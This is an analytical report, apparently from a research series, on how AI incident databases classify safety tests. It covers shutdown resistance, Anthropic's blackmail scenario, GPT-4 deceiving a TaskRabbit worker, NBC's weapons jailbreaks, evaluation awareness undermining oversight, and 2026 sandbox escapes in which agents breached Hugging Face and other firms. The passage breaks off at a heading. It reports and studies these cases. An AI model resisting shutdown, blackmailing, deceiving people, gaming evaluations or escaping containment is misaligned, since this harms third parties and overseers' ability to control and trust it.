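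Palisade responded by removing the ambiguity and rerunning the test. When the instruction made clear that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 out of 100 runs. The figure fell to 2 only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". So, at least for Grok 4, a conflict between two loosely worded requests can't fully explain the resistance, because the first revised instruction had already made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

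The critics are right that the headline rates for OpenAI's models are better evidence of unclear priorities than of resistance to human control. Palisade is right that a clear instruction wasn't enough for every model. But the most emphatic wording worked nearly every time, which would be surprising if Grok 4 had a strong drive to keep running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for the other twelve models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. A news story about o3 would probably not mention those results.

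An editor who recorded the shutdown test would also have to pick a rate, and at least two would be fair summaries of the same research. o3 resisted shutdown in about nine runs out of ten under one set of instructions, and in two runs out of a hundred under another set that differed by a single instruction.

### The case against contrived scenarios

The blackmail scenario is easier to criticize than the shutdown test because it needed so much setup. The emails contain a secret, a deadline and a reason to use the secret to avoid the deadline, although the Agentic Misalignment study placed them among unrelated corporate mail.

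The researchers also ruled out alternatives to misbehavior by implying that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would make the same decision. They did this so that every model with a problem would express it in the same way, which would let them count the cases and compare the models. But they also repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make misbehavior by Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely, so the rates for those two models partly reflect the testers' persistence. They did not tune the prompts to the 14 other models, so a low rate for one of these may mean only that nobody searched for its weak points.

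Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that itself tests advanced models, made a more general criticism. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits to animals too freely, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urged researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

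Anthropic's account shows the first of these habits when it says that models "calculated" that blackmail was their best option and "intentionally" chose harm. Such descriptions rest mostly on text that the models wrote before acting. In one run, for example, a model wrote that self-preservation was critical. That could be evidence of a motive, or the model could have been imitating what threatened computers say in films. Anthropic guessed that the behavior came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, a mistaken belief that the company needed the model, and suspicion of the setup, but it could not tell how much each contributed.

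The criticism that the evidence is anecdotal is less convincing here. Anthropic quotes striking individual runs, such as one in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 wrote to Kyle's wife while posing as an automated security alert, but it also reports rates from 100 runs per model, includes control conditions and systematically varies the goals. The early ape studies would have benefited from these methods. The weakness is in inferring what a model wants from those rates.

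### What a contrived test can still show

When Anthropic published its blackmail study, it knew of no case of this kind in real use and thought the exact scenarios were unlikely to occur. It defended the study as an early warning and did not claim to have measured how often blackmail happens. It argued that the situations were possible, and that something similar would become more likely as companies deployed more agents with more access and less supervision. On this view, a test is useful if it shows what a model can do, even if it can't be used to estimate how often the model will do it.

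The study estimates how often an agent resorts to blackmail when the necessary conditions are present, but not how often those conditions occur in real offices. The risk in any one office could therefore be negligible even with a rate of 96 percent in the study.

Anthropic's test shows that models tend to resort to blackmail under certain conditions, which is a stronger finding than that they are capable of it. Nearly any chatbot can write a threatening email if a novelist asks for one, but people were surprised that these models did it without being asked. Anthropic never instructed a model to blackmail anyone, and in some versions it expressly forbade the use of personal secrets. Under the pressures in the test, and with the alternatives closed off, safety training does not reliably prevent blackmail. This finding is more interesting and harder to dismiss than capability alone, but it also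 depends more on the test's realism, because a model that resorts to blackmail in an obviously fictional scenario may not do so when handling a real inbox.

The criticism and the defense therefore address different questions. Summerfield and colleagues were mainly concerned with what researchers infer about a model's goals and nature, while the defenders were concerned with whether existing safeguards hold in a hard case. One can accept that the safeguards failed and remain agnostic about whether a language model has anything like a wish to survive. Editors of an incident database need only the finding that the safeguards failed, since they record what a system did.

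### Anthropic's later explanation

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, considered two explanations for why its models had behaved this way. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, or the behavior might have come from the model's earlier training on large amounts of text and safety training had failed to discourage it. Anthropic settled on the second. Nearly all of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model used no tools. This had been enough for chatbots but did not prepare a model to act alone with an email account.

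Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model in the blackmail tests read the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. It had most likely learned from science fiction how an AI responds to the threat of being turned off. They tested this idea in two ways. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the Claude character. In the blackmail tests, the AI was called Alex. They also trained a model on invented stories in which an AI behaves well, and the rate of misbehavior fell even though none of the stories dealt with blackmail.

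If this explanation is right, the critics had a point about the planted clues, because the plot itself prompted the behavior. But an agent that falls back on science fiction when its training doesn't cover a situation could do the same in a real office if events there resembled a plot. It could then threaten someone even without a hidden goal.

Anthropic also reported that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation, meaning it never attempts blackmail. The longer version of the report gives reasons to be cautious about concluding that the problem is solved.

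Kutasov and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehavior by training a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declines a similar temptation, but the average rate across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate dropped to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well. These conversations do not resemble the test, so an improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

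Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can reduce misbehavior on the test without fixing the underlying cause. Anthropic trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 this way. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. The run of perfect scores therefore begins with a model that was trained on scenarios closely resembling the test.

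Anthropic published the scenario and its code in 2025, and newspapers retold the story many times, so later models may have read about the test during training. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for their experiments partly because both had finished their initial training before publication and so could not have seen it. A newer model could decline to blackmail Kyle because it recognizes the test.

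Anthropic acknowledged that its auditing methods are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a model choosing catastrophic action on its own. The perfect scores are good evidence that newer Claude models will not blackmail the fictional executive, but weaker evidence of how they would behave under pressures that nobody has published.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has since become the main obstacle to interpreting results of this kind. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. One of its findings, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, was that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in a pre-release test. Google's Gemini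 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reported that Neo Research had also found evaluation awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model may consider whether it is being tested without changing its behavior. To capture this difference, Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during automated audits and counted the cases in which awareness of testing appeared to affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the result as 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't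 correct the published rates.

Other researchers have tried to measure directly how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior, with differing results. Sometimes awareness improves behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

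The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion, from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then mentioned less often that it might be in a test and misbehaved more. Because the researchers intervened on the features themselves, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of verdicts in Claude Opus 4's runs. But suppressing these features could also disturb other things, including a healthy suspicion of strange requests.

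By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. They found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use.

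Hsu and Arnesen think the important factor is what a model believes the test is for. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered that rate. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in deployment. This could reconcile some of the conflicting results. The line that peralice added told the model that the benchmark measured behavior, which is close to naming the purpose.

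### Reading bad and good results

Suppose that a model takes the situation for a test in a share *a* of runs and misbehaves in a share *t* of those. In the remaining runs it takes the situation for real and misbehaves in a share *u*. The rate that a system card reports is then:

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

People who will use the model care mostly about *u*. Excluding runs in which Claude Opus 4 gave no verdict, *a* was about 75 percent, *t* was 6.5 percent and *u* was 55.1 percent. The overall rate was therefore about 19 percent, which is far from both *t* and *u*.

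As awareness rises, a good result becomes less informative. If a newer model takes 96 of 100 runs for tests and never misbehaves, only the other four runs provide evidence about *u*. (UK AISI's figure is for runs in which Mythos 5.2 *considered* that it might be in a test, which is a weaker condition.) At the 95 percent confidence level, four clean runs are compatible with the model misbehaving as much as 53 percent of the time when it thinks the stakes are real. This calculation assumes that awareness strongly affects behavior, which is not true of every model, but a developer who hasn't measured the effect can't rule it out.

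*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside organization declined to give an assessment of a new model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the organization considered its own results unreliable. Such a refusal is useful information, but it would be hard to find in an incident database because there was no incident to record.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation casts less doubt on bad test results than on good ones. A model that misbehaves under that belief may only be playing along, but if the belief is wrong, it can harm real people. UK AISI encountered this problem in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test it was taking. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations.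 The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

They recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation. That seems right, because believing it was only a test excuses a person only if they had good grounds for the belief. A model that reaches the same conclusion on bad grounds, or when it suits the task, can carry the habit into real use. But a bad test result still doesn't show how often the model will misbehave in use. The six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in tests than in use, so a developer's published failure rate may well be too high.

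The awareness problem also makes progress hard to judge. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could be better trained, or they could be better at recognizing an evaluation. Either explanation could also account for the perfect blackmail scores.

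One way to make a model less likely to suspect a test is to build the test from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers take conversations that users had with a recent model, remove identifying details, and have the new model take over. Most of the resulting test is ordinary use, so it gives a much better estimate of how often the model would misbehave after release than invented scenarios do. It is less suited to finding rare behavior. Few of those conversations will include an agent that is about to be replaced and has just read about an affair, so developers who want to know what a model would do in that situation still have to invent it.

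## How the databases filed these cases

The blackmail and shutdown tests involved nobody outside the laboratory, but an earlier test involved a freelance worker. In March 2023, OpenAI disclosed that a pre-release version of GPT-4 had lied to the worker about being human. The AI Incident Database filed the episode as an incident.

### The TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI had given early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) briefly describes one of the tasks. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse, and replied that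 it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

The Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* gives a fuller account, in which the testers did much more of the work. They told the model to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, an email address, a phone number, a debit card with a $250 balance and the fake name Mary Brown. They had not yet built a browsing tool for the model, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand, typing its messages and reporting what appeared on the screen.

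The researcher also wrote one step of the model's reasoning. When a CAPTCHA blocked the login to the new 2Captcha account, the model planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

The model came up with the lie itself. The instructions that ARC published do not mention a disability, although the fake name in them suggests that some deception is acceptable. The worker had already opened the account and solved one CAPTCHA before asking about robots. After the lie, the worker solved a second CAPTCHA, but it expired before the model tried to submit the answer, and the researcher ended the test. The model had meanwhile left the worker a five-star public review and a 10 percent tip.

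The AI Incident Database's *Incident 498* names OpenAI as the developer, OpenAI and "GPT-4 researchers" as the deployers, and OpenAI and the TaskRabbit worker as the harmed parties. Two reports support it: an extract from OpenAI's technical report and The Telegraph's *ChatGPT posed as blind person to pass online anti-bot test* (2023). Neither mentions the researcher's hint or the expired CAPTCHA, and The Telegraph wrote that GPT-4 "overcame" the puzzle. Anyone who reads only these two reports will think the model was more independent and successful than it was. ARC's account would be a useful third report, since Atherton and McGregor tell editors to add sources that contribute material facts.

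Unlike the blackmail test, this test can qualify as an incident under the current guide, mainly because an editor can name a real person, the worker, who received a false answer from an AI system and acted on it.

The harm is slight, though. The worker was paid for a small job, and the guide's list of real-world harms includes financial loss and psychological harm but not deception as such. The closest support is the guide's advice on scams, under which an incident may begin when someone uses deceptive AI-generated material against a target, even if no money has changed hands. The comparison is imperfect because a scammer means to take something from the victim. A better argument is that the worker asked a direct question, apparently cared about the answer, and lost the chance to refuse to work for a machine. Editors could reasonably disagree about whether that is more than an ordinary inconvenience.

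OpenAI's listing as a harmed party is harder to justify. The record doesn't explain it, but the most likely reason is damage to the company's reputation. The database also lists "AI companies facing reputational damage" among the harmed parties in Incident 734, an audit of chatbots. By that reasoning, the blackmail test would qualify too, so the case for including Incident 498 depends on the harm to the worker.

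The record also depends on a choice by the testers. A researcher read the model's lie and typed it into the chat. If the researcher had not sent it, the model would have behaved the same way, but nobody would have been deceived and there would have been no event to file. The record is therefore evidence of both what GPT-4 was inclined to do and what ARC allowed to reach people outside the test.

### Two reports without an incident

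The AI Incident Database also holds press coverage of the blackmail and shutdown tests. Its report 5267 is HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), and report 6140 is Hindustan Times' *AI models bypassed explicit orders to shut down, say researchers* (2025). Each report has its own page with the article's full text, but neither page links to an incident.

On other pages, such links appear at the top under the heading "Associated Incidents". Report 6693, The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), has two. One leads to a record about a 16-year-old who allegedly received guidance on suicide from ChatGPT before dying, and the other to one about mental health crises among ChatGPT users.

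The missing heading probably means that the database holds the blackmail and shutdown articles as issues, but neither page has an "issue" label to confirm this. Submitters have to mark each report as an incident or an issue, and McGregor and colleagues announced in December 2022 that issue reports had become searchable alongside incidents, so a public report that belongs to no incident is probably an issue.

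A report without an incident could also be waiting for a decision. The guide tells people submitting a new incident to leave the incident number blank so that an editor can create one, and it tells editors to preserve unclear reports and seek a review. A pending decision seems unlikely for such well-known stories, but a visitor to the page can't rule it out.

An editor could also have created an incident later without linking these articles to it. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page showed no such incident for the blackmail test. This is limited evidence because the page showed only a few incidents for each role a company can play, though these included other Anthropic tests. In Incident 1613, testers told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to get around a sandbox's network restrictions and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on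 several public websites without being asked. The database's editors were evidently willing to create incidents from Anthropic's test disclosures when a test had effects outside the sandbox. They also created incidents from several 2026 evaluations in which models reached real companies, which are listed on the database's *AI evaluation organizations* page.

Whoever handled these reports does not seem to have been misled by the two articles, though an editor easily could have been. HuffPost's headline refers to "engineers who threatened to take it offline", and although the first sentence mentions testing, the fictional company appears only in the fifth paragraph. Hindustan Times mentions the blackmail in a single sentence that presents the engineer as real.

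Neither test had a victim, so leaving both without an incident is consistent with the guide. The shutdown test also shows that behavior in a test doesn't become an incident just because the model has been released. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI had released o3 a few weeks earlier, so customers were already using the model that Palisade Research tested.

### NBC's jailbreak tests

The database treated another test of released models differently. In 2025, NBC News reporters tried a jailbreak on several OpenAI models. They asked a harmless question, added the jailbreak prompt, and then asked a question the model should have refused to answer. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) reports that they got hundreds of responses with dangerous instructions, including how to make napalm, disguise a biological weapon and build a nuclear bomb.

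The jailbreak prompt worked on o4-mini in 93 percent of attempts and on GPT-5-mini in 49 percent. It worked in 243 of 250 attempts on oss-20b and oss-120b, two models that anyone can download. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, refused in all 20 tests. The models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also refused when the reporters asked them about weapons. NBC sent its findings to OpenAI and did not publish the prompt because it still worked on several of the models.

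The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238* lists "Public safety", "General public" and "National security and intelligence stakeholders" as the harmed parties. Its only report is NBC's article, which doesn't describe anyone using the instructions to hurt people or trying to. A biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University reviewed ten of oss-120b's answers about biological weapons and found individual steps that looked correct, but thought the steps were unlikely to work as a complete set.

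The case meets most of the current guide's requirements. NBC's tests were a bounded series, the models are named, the complaint is about their outputs, and the source is detailed. As with the blackmail test, the harm requirement is harder to meet. Under the guide, editors should name the narrowest group that was actually harmed or nearly harmed, and "General public" is a very broad group. The guide also classes a vulnerability report without harm from exploitation as "generally an issue". A harmful chatbot response isn't an incident on its own, so editors are to look for consequences, such as someone relying on the answer.

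One could still argue that this was near harm, because dangerous instructions reached people outside OpenAI and the system's safeguards failed to stop them. Only the reporters' good intentions kept the instructions from being used, and those intentions were independent of the system, as the guide requires.

But reporters gathering material for a story were never going to build a weapon. If their restraint counted as an outside intervention, every successful jailbreak by a security researcher would be classified as near harm, a result the guide tells editors to avoid. Under the current rules, Incident 1238 should probably be classified as an issue.

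The record's age doesn't fully explain how it was filed. It is dated October 10, 2025, almost a year before Version 2 of the guide, and Atherton and McGregor don't require editors to reclassify older records when the rules change. But McGregor and colleagues had already drawn the relevant distinction in 2022 with the altered street signs, and NBC's article likewise describes a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited. Atherton, who later co-wrote Version 2, edited Incident 1238, so unfamiliarity with the rules is not a plausible explanation either.

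The record's description refers to "normal usage conditions" and "significant real-world safeguard failures", which suggests that the editor gave weight to the products being public and to any customer being able to do what the reporters did. That concern is sensible, but "normal usage" is a generous description of a jailbreak prompt, which is a deliberate attempt to defeat a safeguard. According to the record, the findings also prompted OpenAI to commit to further mitigation, but NBC's article contains only a general statement that the company constantly refines its models.

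Incidents 734 and 859 are exceptions like Incident 1238, and both record outside tests of public chatbots. In Incident 734, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 570 prompts to ten chatbots and found that they repeated Russian disinformation in about a third of their responses. The listed harmed parties include Volodymyr Zelenskyy and "Western democracies". In Incident 859, models gave false information in Spanish about election procedures, and the listed harmed parties include Spanish-speaking American voters.

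These two are somewhat easier to justify as incidents. The false stories in NewsGuard's audit came from an existing network of fake news sites, and ordinary users could plausibly have received similar answers without trying to trick the chatbot, whereas nobody gets instructions for a nerve agent by accident. Still, in all three cases the evidence consists of answers that testers obtained, and the reader has to infer the harm to a broad public. Together, the cases suggest a habit of treating a demonstrated failure in a public chatbot as an incident, even though the guide contains no such rule.

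### Hazard labels in the OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor, which labels news stories automatically, has been more consistent. It labeled three stories about simulated misbehavior as hazards, and each entry includes a short explanation written by a model.

The first entry, the OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability*, concerns Palisade's shutdown tests. According to the explanation, o3's changes to its shutdown script were a malfunction with no reported harm, but the same behavior could plausibly lead to harm in real applications, for example through a loss of control over AI systems. This is a straightforward use of the OECD's definition of a hazard. The explanation also rules out "complementary information" and unrelated news as categories because the behavior is "novel and potentially risky". Novelty is not part of the hazard definition,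 so the model that wrote the explanation appears to have added a criterion.

The entry combines the shutdown tests, in which o3 didn't obey an instruction, with a separate story in which Sean Heelan, an independent researcher, used o3 to find a previously unknown security flaw in the Linux operating system. The two stories have little in common except the model. The entry lists businesses, governments and the general public as affected groups, but a reader can't tell which story they relate to.

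The OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* covers the shutdown tests again, along with the Claude Opus 4 blackmail test. The OECD gives a similar reason for the hazard label, which is that nobody has been harmed yet, but a model that refuses to shut down and threatens its operators could plausibly cause harm or disruption. Anyone counting hazards will therefore count Palisade's tests twice.

This second entry lists "Workers" as affected stakeholders and "Psychological" among the types of harm, along with reputational harm and harm to human rights. Its summary mentions research experiments but describes "blackmail threats against engineers" without saying that the engineer was invented. That information was available in the press; Fortune (2025), for instance, called the test fictional in the first sentence of its summary.

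The field is called "Affected stakeholders", with nothing to indicate that the effect is hypothetical. A researcher who filtered the monitor for psychological harm to workers would get this entry along with any cases in which real workers had suffered. A hazard is about possible harm, so these fields could describe who would suffer, and how, if the behavior occurred in a real office. In that case the entries are right, since an AI system that blackmailed an employee would probably distress them.

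The OECD's monitor was also inconsistent about whether to list potential victims. Its entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* covers research in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail, deception and cheating in high-pressure simulations. The finding is similar to the one about Claude Opus 4, and the monitor again chose the hazard label, because the model could plausibly cause harm "if deployed or misused". It rejected the incident label because the story reported experiments and no actual harm. But the entry on Claude Opus 4 lists workers as affected stakeholders, while this one lists no stakeholders and no types of harm. Workers should appear in both entries if the field is for potential victims, and in neither if it is for actual victims.

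The summaries suggest a reason for the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary mentions simulations and states that no real-world harm occurred, while Claude Opus 4's describes threats against engineers. The wording of the news coverage may have influenced the details of each entry without changing its label. That would be better than having the label depend on how a journalist began the story, but it would still make the harm fields unreliable for tests.

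The monitor distinguishes simulations from tests that break into real systems. In the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the explanation is that a malfunction "directly caused" unauthorized access. The monitor can also miss part of a story. In the OECD's *Anthropic's AI Model Claude Mythos Raises Security Concerns and Reveals Emotional Mechanisms* (2026), it labeled coverage of Claude Mythos Preview a hazard because the model could find and exploit software flaws but nobody had reported actual harm. The AI Incident Database recorded the same model's posts to public websites as an incident. The two collections don't necessarily disagree about the posts, because the monitor's explanation focuses on the model's hacking ability and Anthropic's controls over access.

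### Comparing the labels

The table sets out the five main cases. "AIID" stands for the AI Incident Database and "AIM" for the OECD's monitor.

| Case | Release status | Run setting | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | Early version, before release | Test connected to real systems | AIID: incident |
| Claude Opus 4 blackmail | Before release | Simulation | AIID: no incident, probably an issue; AIM: hazard |
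| o3 shutdown | Released | Simulation | AIID: no incident, probably an issue; AIM: hazard |
| NBC's jailbreak of four OpenAI models | Released | Reporters' test of public models | AIID: incident |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmail and cheating | Not stated in the entry | Simulation | AIM: hazard |

The rules explain why the AI Incident Database treated the TaskRabbit case and the blackmail test differently. In both, a model that had not yet been released deceived or threatened someone to achieve its goal, but the TaskRabbit worker was a real person and the blackmail target was fictional. Release status made no difference, which is right under a definition based on harm.

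They also explain why the same test can be a hazard in the OECD's monitor and have no incident record in the AI Incident Database. The two collections use different terms but handle the blackmail and shutdown tests in largely the same way. Both kept them, and neither treated them as events that had harmed someone. If the database does hold them as issues, the remaining difference is mostly visibility, because the monitor gives a hazard its own entry with a summary and an explanation, while an issue in the database is just an article on a page.

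The rules don't explain why NBC's jailbreak is an incident and the o3 shutdown test is not. Both involved released models, testers who set out to provoke a failure, and no victim. The most likely explanation is that a member of the public could repeat NBC's test with an ordinary chatbot, while few people give o3 a set of math problems and a script that will turn it off. An editor may well think NBC's test is closer to real harm. If so, the guide should state that criterion and limit it, because security researchers publish successful jailbreaks of public models all the time and the database could not give each one an incident number.

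The rules also don't account for whom the records list as deployers. Incident 498 follows the guide's definition by listing the researchers who ran GPT-4, but Incident 1238 lists OpenAI and the models and leaves out the NBC reporters who wrote the prompts. A search for harm caused by OpenAI's own deployments will therefore return NBC's experiment.

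## Tests that affected real organizations

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models in their tests had also attacked real targets. In each case, the testers had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do. The organizations the models attacked had not agreed to take part in the tests.

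### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to its own models. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models got out and searched for the benchmark's solutions, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

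OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

- **May 26:** An agent in a training run reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a later outage did not grasp its significance.
- **July 4 to 8:** Heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests, and agents were back on the internet by July 8.
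- **July 9:** An agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform.
- **July 10 to 12:** Agents found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, entered the company's systems and spread through several server clusters.
- **July 13 to 19:** Agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.
- **July 19 to 21:** A security alert led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and went public the next day.

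The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets. The security news site The Record reported that Hugging Face found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services. They used two of these accounts to relay traffic and store data, and only read the other two.

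None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but they kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring also checked how they had found it.

OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that drove most of the activity, delayed large training runs and began notifying the owners of the affected accounts. It called the episode a "warning shot", and Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it "possibly the first of its kind". Hugging Face published its own 23-page investigation, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted with the short update OpenAI had offered by then. Database editors could therefore compare the developer's account with one from the victim, which no system card provides.

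The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026) lists OpenAI as developer and deployer, and OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties. An editor inferred the date, July 11, from Hugging Face's account, and OpenAI's later chronology supports it. Listing OpenAI as harmed is better justified here than in the record of the TaskRabbit worker, because OpenAI lost control of its own servers and secrets. But the list of harmed parties omits the owners of the four accounts and the Modal customer, even though one of the attached articles is about that customer.

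The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the same intrusion. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* classifies the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure, but the effects the companies described, mainly stolen credentials and copied data, better fit the OECD's category of harm to property. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* adds harm to human or fundamental rights without explaining whose. More importantly, both entries correctly label the intrusion an incident, because harm had already occurred.

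### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It notified the organizations on July 27, though it could reach only two of the three at first, and neither of those had noticed the intrusion. It published its findings on July 30.

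All three cases came from exercises run with Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but its instructions did not limit where it could look. It actually had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

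In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. That search relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to review the cases independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

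| Model | Runs | Effect outside the test | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's system | Not yet studied in depth; attacked after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from one company and deleted records | Recognized the company as real and continued |
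| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into a company's application and downloaded files | Assumed a simulation, later recognized a real company and stopped |

The Opus 4.7 case is the clearest example of a model continuing after it had recognized a real target. The fictional company's name happened to match a real company's web address. In all four runs the model eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

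Irregular's environment had the same fault when the company tested OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI (2026), one model mistook a real website for its fictional target, again because the names matched, and broke into it.

Anthropic's explanation of its cases changed between July and September. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed and seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed. When it showed pieces of evidence from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said that it was dealing with real systems in about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic now attributes the behavior partly to biased reasoning and partly to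 recklessness in pursuing a task.

The later explanation is better supported because it rests on experiments as well as on the models' written reasoning. But which explanation is right makes little difference for an incident database, because a company whose records were deleted by a model has lost them in either case.

### Incident 1627

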